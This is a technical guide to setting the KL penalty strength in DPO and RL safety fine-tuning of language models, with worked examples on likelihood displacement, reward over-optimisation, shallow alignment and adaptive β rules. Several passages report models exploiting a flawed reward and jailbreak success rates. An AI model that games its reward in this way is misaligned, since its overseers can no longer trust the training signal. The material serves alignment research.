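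These figures probably overstate what a carefully tuned DPO run would do. The researchers ran DPO as a comparison for their own method and used DPO's default settings for every model. The peak learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, was 200 times TRL's default for DPO, although the researchers trained small add-on matrices, which usually need higher rates than full training. At that rate, the models may have drifted far even at an ordinary β.

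Rewording a refused prompt is the simplest test for spreading over-refusal. If the model refuses to explain how to "kill" a process but explains how to "end" one, it can answer the question and is reacting to the word. XSTest allows a more systematic test, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A model that refuses both kinds about equally often is no longer distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones. The same check applies when a reasoning or coding score drops at a very low β, as in the sweep by Shen and colleagues, because some of the answers marked wrong may be refusals.

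### Likelihood displacement

In likelihood displacement, the preferred response becomes less likely even as its probability relative to the rejected response grows. The lost probability must go to other responses, and the DPO loss does not restrict which ones.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term "likelihood displacement" and produced the effect in a very simple setting. In each run, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, using preferred and rejected responses of one token each. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

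#### Why preferring "No" can produce "Yes"

The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its hidden vector and that token's vector. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Both words express disagreement, so that part of their meaning largely cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining direction may have little to do with disagreement.

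An invented vocabulary of three tokens shows the effect. In each vector, the first number stands for disagreement and the second for plainness. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2.5, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.5, 2), which is mostly plainness. A push of one unit in this direction adds 1 to the score of "No" and 3 to the score of "Yes", and takes 3.25 from "Never". Starting from a hidden vector of (1, 1), the probabilities change as follows:

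| Units moved | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Log-ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0 nats |
| 1 | 87.8% | 0.3% | 11.9% | 4.25 nats |
| 2 | 50.0% | under 0.01% | 50.0% | 8.5 nats |
| 3 | 11.9% | under 0.01% | 88.1% | 12.75 nats |

The log-ratio gap grows throughout, so the loss keeps falling. At first the probability of "No" also rises, mostly with probability that moves from "Never". Once "Never" has almost no probability left, probability moves from "No" to "Yes".

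β determines how far along this path training goes before the pair loses most of its influence, which happens at a gap of about 3/β. At β = 0.5, the gap is then 6 nats and "No" still has 76%. At β = 0.1, it is 30 nats and "No" has 0.004%. A higher β can therefore stop the run before the damage is done, but the direction of the push comes from the pair and stays the same.

Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO as well as DPO, and also in models that had not had supervised fine-tuning. Displacement isn't always harmful. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of the token "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the tokens that became notably more likely were other forms of the same word, such as lower-case "yes".

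#### Refusal training that made models comply

The same group then tried to make two moderately safe models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to pick the preferred response when both had the same label. They trained each model with DPO on 85% of its pairs and kept the rest for testing.

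Both models became less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on the test prompts. The training did not target helpfulness, so the drop was not a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

The main problem was ties, pairs in which both responses were refusals or neither was. The models already refused so often that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Those pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another, much as the earlier experiment trained it to prefer "No" over "Never", and some of the probability that refusals lost went to harmful answers. Training on either kind of tie alone lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset.

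To find such pairs before training, they derived a similarity score from the hidden vectors, called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,\,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^{2}.$$

The score compares two sums of hidden vectors. H_w sums the vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H_l does the same for the rejected response. The score is high when the two sums point the same way and H_l is large. In experiments on subsets of 512 general preference pairs, the preferred responses lost the most probability where the score was highest and gained probability where it was lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this loss.

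Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models also prevented the fall. These experiments compared sets of pairs, so they don't show how much a higher β would have helped.

These results complicate the advice to train on a model's own answers. The model itself generated the pairs that caused the damage, but it generated them all before training began. *Retaining by Doing* likewise found that supervised training on answers collected once from the starting model caused severe forgetting. DPO on a safe model's own answers adds another problem, because many pairs will contain two refusals. A developer can count and remove those pairs before training with little effort.

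A 2026 result shows that displacement need not make a model less safe. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Gemma-2 with DPO, the likelihood of the preferred responses fell sharply, but the model's attack success rate on HarmBench also fell, from 42.0% to 6.7%. The likely reason is that their training pairs, built from safety labels, contrasted safe responses with unsafe ones, which pushed the model away from compliance. Its AlpacaEval quality score still dropped from 4.37 to 3.58 out of 5. Displacement may have contributed, though the experiment does not separate it from other kinds of drift.

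Length may also matter here. Before the correction for length, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one in pairs with high similarity scores. Pairs that prefer a short refusal to a long harmful answer have the same pattern.

The loss, the log-ratio gap and preference accuracy can all improve during displacement, so the developer has to plot the log-probability of the preferred responses separately. If it falls, the next step is to sample answers to the training prompts and read them, since this is the only way to tell whether the probability went to a reworded refusal or to compliance.

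### Over-optimising a flawed reward

The 2022 study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted a curve to the way that training against a reward model first helps and then harms. For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score, which stood in for human judgement, was approximately

$$G(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the reward model used in training. The gold score rises, reaches a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. It is back at its starting value when d is e times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak. If the peak is at 20 nats, the formula predicts that a model at about 150 nats is no better than before training. The reward used in training can go on rising well after the peak, so it gives no warning.

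The KL penalty did not raise this curve, so a weak penalty does its harm here by letting the run pass the peak. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues from economic theory that reinforcement learning from human feedback can amplify errors in a learned reward.

In safety training, the outputs may converge on one template, such as the same apology and list of helplines, while the reward climbs. Over-refusal can look similar, and a reward model that overrates refusals can cause it. The developer can check for this by having the reward model score a good answer and a refusal for each of a set of harmless prompts. If the refusals score higher, the reward is at fault, and longer training at any β will make over-refusal worse. Otherwise, the refusals have probably spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones.

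A more general check is to save the model at intervals and have a judge not used in training score each version. If the training reward rises between versions while the judge's score falls, the likely cause is over-optimisation.

#### The heavy-tail objection

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that a KL penalty can fail completely for some kinds of reward error. The argument depends on how often the reward is wrong by an enormous amount. Errors are light-tailed if their probability falls at least exponentially as they get larger, as in a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly.

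Suppose that the share of the reference model's responses with a reward above t is 1/t², and that these extreme rewards are all mistakes. Responses with a reward above one million then make up one in a trillion. If the model is changed to write one of them once in 10,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before, the average reward rises by at least 100, although the other 9,999 answers are no better. The KL divergence is only about 0.002 nats, so at β = 0.5 the penalty is about 0.001.

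A higher β does not help, because the model can still gain more reward than it loses to the penalty by favouring an even rarer and more overrated response. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the response's rarity, while the reward grows much faster. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, raising the average reward by m standard deviations requires at least m²/2 nats of divergence from the original model, so beyond some point the penalty always exceeds the gain.

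Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme rewards in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They warned that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, which are common in other fields.

Developers can also limit the reward, for example by using a judge that gives 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The judge's error then cannot exceed 1, so it cannot outweigh an arbitrarily large penalty. This helps less when β is very small, because a value of 0.001 hardly restrains the model even with a reward between 0 and 1.

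The objection also concerns which models would score best, and training may never find those models. PPO and GRPO learn from sampled answers, and a one-in-a-trillion response will not turn up among them. A model could still move towards such responses gradually if each small step earned a little more reward.

Another possible reply is to use Huang and colleagues' stricter χ² penalty, which grows with the probability ratio itself. In the example, this penalty would be several thousand before multiplication by β, enough to outweigh the gain at β = 0.1. But if the share of responses with a reward above t fell only as 1/t, a model could avoid this penalty too, by producing ever more extreme responses at ever lower rates.

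In safety fine-tuning with a bounded judge, ordinary mistakes are therefore a bigger concern than heavy-tailed errors. If the judge accepts polite refusals of harmless questions, its error is bounded, but it will occur in almost every batch that contains such questions.

### From symptom to likely cause

One run can show several of these problems at once, so finding one cause does not rule out the others.

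| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent wrong answers where nothing is sensitive | Forgetting | Add worked examples and sample several answers; a real loss remains |
| Multiple-choice score below chance | Broken answer format or refusals | Count the answers without a permitted letter |
| Refusals of harmless prompts with alarming words | Over-refusal spreading from harmful prompts | Reword the prompt without the alarming word |
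| Preference accuracy rises while refusals of harmful prompts or answer quality fall | Likelihood displacement | Plot the preferred responses' log-probability alone, then read new answers |
| Reward rises while answers converge on one template | Over-optimised reward | Rescore saved versions with an independent judge |
| Repetition or nonsense on every kind of prompt | Excessive drift | Compare KL divergence with the next β up, then halve the learning rate |

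## Which safety gains are lost when the penalty is too strong

When the penalty is too strong, the model hardly changes, so it usually passes its capability tests. Its average safety score may also rise. The prompts that still draw unsafe answers tend to be the ones the reference model handled worst, and training may have barely improved the model's answers to them.

### How the reference model's mistakes survive

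At a high β, a prompt that the reference model answers safely one time in a thousand stays almost as unsafe as it was, as the earlier worked example showed. A similar limit applies to the stored pairs in DPO. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive it from the solution of the objective. Suppose the log-probability of the harmful response is c nats higher than that of the refusal under the reference model, and a share α of people prefer the refusal. At the optimum,

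$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_w|x)}{\pi^{*}(y_l|x)}=e^{-c}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The refusal becomes the more probable of the two only if α is greater than σ(βc). The table gives the share of people who would have to prefer it:

| Harmful response's lead under the reference model | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 50.5% | 55% | 73% |
| 10 nats | 52.5% | 73% | 99.3% |
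| 40 nats | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |

A lead of 10 nats is not unusual. Two 100-token responses have it if they differ by 0.1 nats per token.

Real training runs stop well short of the optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues also prove that a pair ends up in the right order only when its DPO loss falls to −log σ(βc) or below, where c is the reference model's log-probability lead for the wrong response. For a 10-nat lead, the loss must fall to 0.31 at β = 0.1 but to 0.007 at β = 0.5. They trained three models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In a run with Pythia-2.8B, when the loss on held-out pairs reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the progress was on pairs the reference model already ranked correctly. They did not vary β in this experiment, so it does not show how much a higher β worsens the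 problem.

### Finding the failures that an average hides

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied DPO at β = 0.1 to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safety training other people had removed. On three sets of harmful prompts, DPO cut the average share of unsafe answers from 85% to 23.5%. After DPO, the average attack success rate under five kinds of jailbreak was 37.4%.

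The models gave unsafe answers 16.5% of the time for types of harm that each made up at least 5% of the training data, and 29.7% of the time for rarer types. Malware and cyberattacks accounted for 2.1% of the training prompts but 11.8% of the test prompts, and the models gave unsafe answers to 24.2% of those test prompts.

These failures were due in large part to the order of the training data rather than the penalty. With β and the reference model unchanged, introducing the easier pairs first lowered the average rate of unsafe answers by 9.7 points. The full method, which also replaced the reference model with the latest trained model between stages, lowered it by 13.6 points. A developer who had responded to the 23.5% figure by lowering β might have sacrificed some capability for a gain that a better ordering of the data would have provided.

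A second way to split the results is by the reference model's own failure rate. The developer samples perhaps 20 answers per prompt from the reference model and groups the prompts by how many are unsafe. A fresh batch of answers should then supply the "before" score, because the prompts that look worst in a small sample are partly just unlucky. In this invented example, each group has the same number of prompts, and both trained models have an average attack success rate of about 40%:

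| Unsafe answers, reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 12% | 2% |
| 90% | 55% | 60% |
| 99% | 93% | 99% |

In model A, the odds of an unsafe answer fell by a factor of about seven in every group of prompts. The KL penalty produces this pattern at β = 0.5 when safe answers earn a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0, so lowering β should make unsafe answers rarer in every group. In model B, the odds fell by a factor of 37 or more in the two easier groups but did not fall in the hardest. Missing training data is a more likely cause than the penalty. Perhaps no training pair resembles the hardest prompts, or a GRPO run never sampled a safe answer to them. These patterns only suggest a cause, because updates for one prompt also affect others.

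Some failures are too rare to appear in either split. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 per million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts, so the method can forecast risks at up to a thousand times the tested volume. This forecast is most useful for a conservative setting, because the remaining failures there may be concentrated in a few prompts.

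### Safety training that changes only the opening

Safety training can also leave a model's predictions for the later part of a response almost unchanged. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the KL divergence between the pretrained and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

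A model can get a good safety score this way because the opening of a response largely determines the rest. At least 96% of the safety-trained models' responses to 330 harmful requests began with one of a few stock refusals. When the researchers made the pretrained Llama begin with such a phrase, with no further training, the share of its answers that were unsafe fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

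The penalty is not the main cause of this shallowness, though it can limit how much training corrects it. If the reference model rarely turns a bad opening into a refusal, a high β keeps such recoveries rare. In practice, reinforcement learning seldom gets far enough for this limit to matter because, as Qi and colleagues point out, a model that reliably opens with a refusal produces hardly any bad openings to learn from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. When the early tokens almost completely determine the rest of the response, the gradients at later positions are small, whatever the training objective.

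Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary instructions and the answers the model had given to those instructions before this training. The model's divergence from the pretrained model increased at later tokens. Across eight attack tests, success rates fell from 37–84% to 1–19%, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The added safety came from changing the training data rather than the penalty strength β.

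Later work suggests that shallowness depends on the training method. *A2D* (2025) found it in diffusion language models too, which do not have to generate text from left to right. Kumar and colleagues measured how far training had lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, ordinary DPO lowered it by an average of 3.3 nats per token, and their full method by 9.0. Even ordinary DPO's effect therefore extended well past the opening, perhaps because it trains on every token of the stored harmful response. General drift could also cause such drops, although their full method stayed within about three points of ordinary DPO on two capability tests and refused almost no harmless prompts.

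*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and low divergence on general prompts, which together are a better sign than depth alone. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the divergence instead builds while the model assesses the request, peaks around its decision and then fades. There is also evidence that models can still recognise harm after the opening of a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful responses became easier to distinguish from a model's internal activations, read at inserted marker tokens, as the responses went on.

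### Different constraints for different tokens

Qi and colleagues also proposed varying β by position, but for a later stage, when someone fine-tunes a model that is already safe. The safe model serves as the reference, and the loss on each token is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

The penalty strength β_t is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Every token starts with a weight of 1 in the gradient, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Once a token's log-probability has risen by 2 nats, its weight is still 0.90 at β_t = 0.1 but only 0.04 at β_t = 2. The probabilities of the opening tokens therefore soon stop changing, while the rest of the response can still adapt to the new task.

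For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate started at 1.5%. The table shows what later fine-tuning on three harmless tasks did to it:

| Task | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

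The constraint preserved most of the safety on the first two tasks with little loss in task performance. On GSM8K, it prevented a small safety loss but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Gemma lost almost no safety on these tasks even with ordinary fine-tuning, so the constraint could do little to improve it.

These values would be a poor choice for the original safety training. If the reference model usually complies with harmful requests, strongly constraining the opening tokens makes refusal harder to learn.

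Training can also treat tokens differently depending on their content. *EOPSA* (2026) and *SafeSteer* (2026) train a model to imitate a safer teacher. In *EOPSA*, safety-related tokens made up 29% of the candidate tokens but 48% of the KL divergence from the teacher, and much of the rest was due to style. *SafeSteer* computes its training loss only on safety-related tokens, to preserve general abilities. In both methods the KL term pulls the model towards the teacher, so raising its coefficient would not make training more conservative.

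### Whether safety survives later fine-tuning

Constraints on later fine-tuning help only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead tried to make the original safety training more durable. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), modifies GRPO to maximise

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

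The first term replaces the average reward and gives extra weight to bad answers. At λ = 0.2, four answers that each earn 0.75 count as 0.75, while three that earn 1 and one that earns 0 count as 0.27, though their average is the same. The formula comes from maximising the worst average reward among all models within a certain KL divergence of the trained one, on the assumption that later fine-tuning will stay within that range.

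Researchers trained a Mistral and a Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 harmful prompts, scored for safety, and 1,000 harmless prompts, scored for helpfulness. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on ordinary instructions or GSM8K and measured safety again. In 48 such fine-tuning runs with Mistral, most models moved between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token. Helpfulness collapsed in models that moved more than 0.3.

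In one ablation, they compared settings that preserved the helpfulness reward and kept the model's output about as varied as before. Among these, settings with a lower β had a larger KL divergence from the reference model and a higher safety reward after later fine-tuning. They show this only in a plot and don't give the size of the gain. They argue that a strong penalty leaves too little room to find a model whose close neighbours are also safe.

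Capabilities held up fairly well in the main Mistral experiment at λ = 0.2. Before any later fine-tuning, the safety-trained model had lost 3.0 points on IFEval and 1.8 on GSM8K, gained 2.4 on HumanEval and barely changed on MMLU.

Whether the ablation's result holds for other methods is only a hypothesis. FRPO optimises for safety that lasts through further training, so it can use the extra freedom that a weaker penalty gives. Ordinary GRPO and DPO do not, and the same freedom may lead to stock phrases or over-refusal. The ablation also measured a reward rather than an attack success rate. The result still matters for anyone whose model will undergo more training, because two settings that look equally safe now may differ afterwards. Developers can check this by fine-tuning the best candidates from a sweep on the same ordinary dataset and repeating the safety tests.

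### The case for staying close

The best argument for a conservative setting is that safety labels are often wrong. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check two widely used datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because "preferred" meant only the safer of the two. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, since annotators had often rejected them for being unhelpful. Only about one pair in eight had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. Fitting the raw data closely would have taught a model many things other than safety.

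The thresholds in the table also mean that a stronger penalty can preserve safety when the reference model is right and most of the labels are wrong. Suppose the reference model favours a refusal by 10 nats, but 80% of the labels favour the harmful response. The optimum then favours the harmful response at β = 0.1, but still favours the refusal at β = 0.5.

Nobody can test every skill that users depend on, but a model that stays close to the reference model is unlikely to have lost an untested one. Measurements are also more trustworthy near the reference model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that early in DPO training, the win rate of Pythia's written answers rose along with its accuracy at ranking stored pairs. Further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept improving while the win rate fell. The test loss also kept falling, so it didn't show the decline in win rate.

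A model that has made a small safety gain and passed its tests can be the starting point for another run at a lower β. If new damage appears, the developer knows which step caused it. A developer who lowers β too far at once may learn about a lost skill from users, after release.

### The case for moving further

The failures that remain under a strong penalty may be the ones that matter most. If a model becomes safer on insults but not on malware, its average safety improves without much reducing the harm it could do. Determined users can also retry. In Shen and colleagues' sweep, the model trained at β = 0.01 resisted 93.6% of jailbreak attempts. If attempts were independent, a user who made ten would succeed at least once 48% of the time, compared with 16% at β = 0.005. Real attempts are not independent, but repeating them still improves an attacker's chances.

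The penalty preserves the reference model's faults as strongly as its skills. If the reference model favours a harmful response by 10 nats, the fine-tuned model still favours it at β = 0.5, even if 99% of people prefer the alternative. IPO's finite target has a similar effect, which helps explain its small safety gains.

Unsafe behaviour that remains after safety fine-tuning can cause problems again in later reinforcement learning, which reinforces only what the model already does. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that, in one training environment, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned to exploit the reward in harmful ways, while safety-trained models of the same size did so little or not at all.

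A strong penalty (high β) suits a model that is already fairly safe and has a limited set of known users, such as an internal assistant for a company's engineers. It also suits developers with unchecked labels or few capability tests, and products with a separate filter that catches much of what the model misses. A lower β is easier to justify for a public chatbot, or for a model that acts through tools, where one unsafe answer can become an unsafe action. The case for lowering it is strongest for open-weight releases, because anyone can fine-tune the model or run it without a filter. If the labels in these cases are poor, developers should clean them before lowering β.

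### When nothing seems to have changed

A strong penalty, weak data, too few steps and a low learning rate can each leave a model that behaves much like its reference. To tell these causes apart in DPO, the most useful first check is the log-ratio gap on the training pairs. Suppose the gap has reached 6 nats. At β = 0.5, the loss is 0.05 and each pair has only about 5% of its possible influence left, so the penalty is holding the model back. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.44 and each pair still has 35%, so the model could have moved much further from the reference with more steps or a higher learning rate.

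| Cause | What the training log shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty too strong | Low DPO loss but a small gap in nats | Repeat with β divided by three |
| Too few steps | Loss still falling when the run ends | Continue at a constant learning rate |
| Learning rate too low | Loss close to 0.69 throughout | Triple the learning rate for a short run |
| Weak data | Low loss and a large gap, but new answers are no safer | Read the pairs, then train on a small set checked by hand |

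The loss curve can flatten before the model has finished learning, because many schedules reduce the learning rate to zero by the end of a run.

A short run on about 50 carefully checked pairs can help separate bad data from bad settings. If the model learns them quickly at the same β and learning rate, the settings work and the full dataset is suspect. If it doesn't, the developer can change the learning rate first and then β. For pairs that stay in the wrong order, the formula from Chen, Malladi and colleagues helps narrow down the cause. The penalty is a plausible cause when βc is large. A pair with a small βc needed only a modest fall in loss, so its label or the length of the run is worth checking.

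In GRPO, the developer should count the groups that contain both safe and unsafe answers. If there are almost none, a lower β will not help. If there are many and the reward has still levelled off, the penalty may be the cause, as long as β is large enough to matter on that reward's scale. A model that starts out fairly safe can also learn slowly. Sabbaghi and colleagues gave Qwen three passes over the data and Mistral two, because Qwen's initial rewards were higher and more uniform, which made its gradients smaller.

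More steps and a higher learning rate both move the model further, but they are not interchangeable. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Mistral on ordinary instructions, raising the learning rate tenfold increased the KL divergence only slightly, but helpfulness fell sharply. If the loss is still falling at the end of a run, it is safer to try extending the run before raising the learning rate.

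## Changing the strength during and after training

A fixed β applies the same penalty to drift for every training pair, from the first step to the last. Developers can instead change β during training, keep β fixed and update the reference model, or train once and choose the strength afterwards.

### Steering β towards a target KL

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the divergence instead and let a controller adjust β. The developer supplies a target and a starting β. At each update, the controller takes the measured divergence and calculates

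$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

The error e is the distance from the target as a fraction of the target. Clipping limits it to 20%, so β changes by at most 2% per update. Here are three updates with invented measurements, a target of 8 nats and a starting β of 0.1:

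| Measured KL | Error | Error after clipping | New β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nats | +0.50 | +0.20 | 0.1020 |
| 8.8 nats | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.1030 |
| 6 nats | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0.1010 |

Every run starts at a divergence of zero, so the controller begins by weakening the penalty. After 100 updates at the maximum rate, β has fallen to 13% of its starting value, and raising it back takes about 100 more. If the divergence grows quickly, it can overshoot the target in the meantime.

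The correction can also cause problems. In one PPO run in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward began to fall partway through training because the model had moved so far that the penalty dominated the reward. The controller also does not remove the need to search for a starting β. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still searched between 0.2 and 0.4. It discarded every run with a final divergence above 20, since those models tended to write repetitive text that exploited the reward.

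In safety training, a target can also make the model change more than safety requires. If the reference model already answers safely 90% of the time, it can become fully safe by moving about 0.1 nats. With a target of 8 nats, the controller would keep lowering β until the model had moved 8 nats, and most of that change would add no safety. Developers can avoid this by never letting β fall below its starting value, which makes the target an upper limit.

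### Setting β for each batch or pair

DPO training doesn't sample new answers, so most adaptive rules for DPO rely on the stored pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that β both penalises drift and scales the preference margin. For a given log-ratio gap, raising β makes a pair's gradient larger when the preference margin is below about 1.28 and smaller when it is above that. A temporary rise in β therefore strengthens training on pairs the model doesn't yet rank clearly and weakens it on pairs the model already ranks by a wide margin.

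#### β-DPO

The best β can depend on the data. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 42% to 33% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH). When they replaced the rejected responses with ones from a supervised fine-tuned model, which made the two responses in each pair easier to tell apart, a higher β helped.

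Their rule takes the average preference margin in the current batch, M̄, and compares it with a running average over past batches, M₀:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\beta_0\,[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)],\qquad M_0\leftarrow\mu M_0+(1-\mu)\bar M.$$

Here β₀ is the usual fixed value, α sets how strongly β reacts to the batch's average margin, and μ sets how slowly the running average M₀ moves. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.6 and M₀ = 0.5, a batch with an average margin of 1.0 gets a β of 0.13, and one with an average margin of 0.1 gets 0.076. The method also drops a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs whose margins are far from the running average, because these may be mislabelled or uninformative.

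Part of the gain comes from this filter. For the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the changing β alone added 1.0 point to the win rate and the filter alone added 2.8. At 2.8 billion parameters, the changing β added 3.7 points and the filter 1.9. With both, the win rate rose from 26.2% to 30.2% for the smallest model and from 51.5% to 57.1% for the largest. The ordinary DPO runs appear to have used a β of 0.1 for every model size, so the gain might be smaller against DPO runs with β tuned for each size.

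Wu and colleagues also tried a separate β for each pair, calculated by the same formula. On a mixture with 40% easy pairs, the win rate was 29.2% with a fixed β, 34.9% with a β per batch and 16.8% with a β per pair. They attribute the low per-pair result to unusual pairs, which received extremely high or low values of β.

#### ε-DPO

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* nevertheless sets β for each pair, in small steps. Its method, ε-DPO, works as follows:

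1. Estimate how the model would behave if its β were slightly lower, β/(1 + ε), or slightly higher, β/(1 − ε).
2. For each pair, calculate the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one under the current model and both estimates.
3. If the log-odds rise steadily as β falls, use the lower β for that pair. If they rise steadily as β rises, use the higher one. Otherwise keep β.
4. After the update, set β to the average of the values used in the batch.

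Suppose β = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and a batch has four pairs. If two pairs get the lower value (0.091), one gets the higher value (0.111) and one stays at 0.1, the next step starts from 0.098. The estimates need no extra pass through either model because they combine outputs DPO has already calculated.

A Llama-3-8B model trained with ε-DPO won 46.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length, against 40.3% with DPO and 43.4% with β-DPO. The DPO and β-DPO scores come from other papers, so training details may differ. A better test used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and HH data, with each method run at β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The best ε-DPO model still beat the best DPO model.

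ε-DPO tends to raise β for pairs with small margins, whereas β-DPO raises it for batches with large ones. Both papers report gains over a fixed β, although they move it in opposite directions. The gains may therefore owe something to the filter, to a lower average β or to the choice of baseline, and it is too early to treat either rule as the right one.

#### DualLoop-DPO

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, combines a fast reaction to uncertainty with a slow reaction to drift. The fast loop calculates the β for the current batch from the batch's entropy H, and the slow loop adjusts the underlying value:

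$$\beta_{\text{total}}=\beta_{\text{base}}(1+4H),\qquad \beta_{\text{base}}\leftarrow\beta_{\text{base}}\exp\!\left(0.01\cdot\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{avg}}-0.04}{0.04}\right).$$

KL_avg is a running average of the measured divergence. With a base of 0.1, an entropy of 0.5 raises β to 0.3 for that batch. If the average divergence is 0.08, twice the target, the base rises by only 1%. The slow loop leaves the base unchanged when the average is within 10% of the target, and keeps it between 0.05 and 2.

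Chai writes that a high β causes drift, yet the slow loop raises β when the divergence is too high. Raising β works for pairs with large margins, but it can add to the drift early in a run, when margins are small. The experiments used one seed and ran for 120 steps on about 300 pairs, which is short enough for this early effect to matter.

DualLoop-DPO beat the best of three fixed β values in 86.3% of judgements, but that value, 0.2, was the highest one tried. The win rates are also not very consistent with each other. In a smaller test, the fixed β of 0.2 beat the untrained model about 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that judges measure a single quality, these two results imply that DualLoop-DPO should beat the untrained model about 98% of the time, but it did so only 87% of the time. Against β-DPO, one judge model preferred DualLoop-DPO in 91% of cases and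 the other in 64%.

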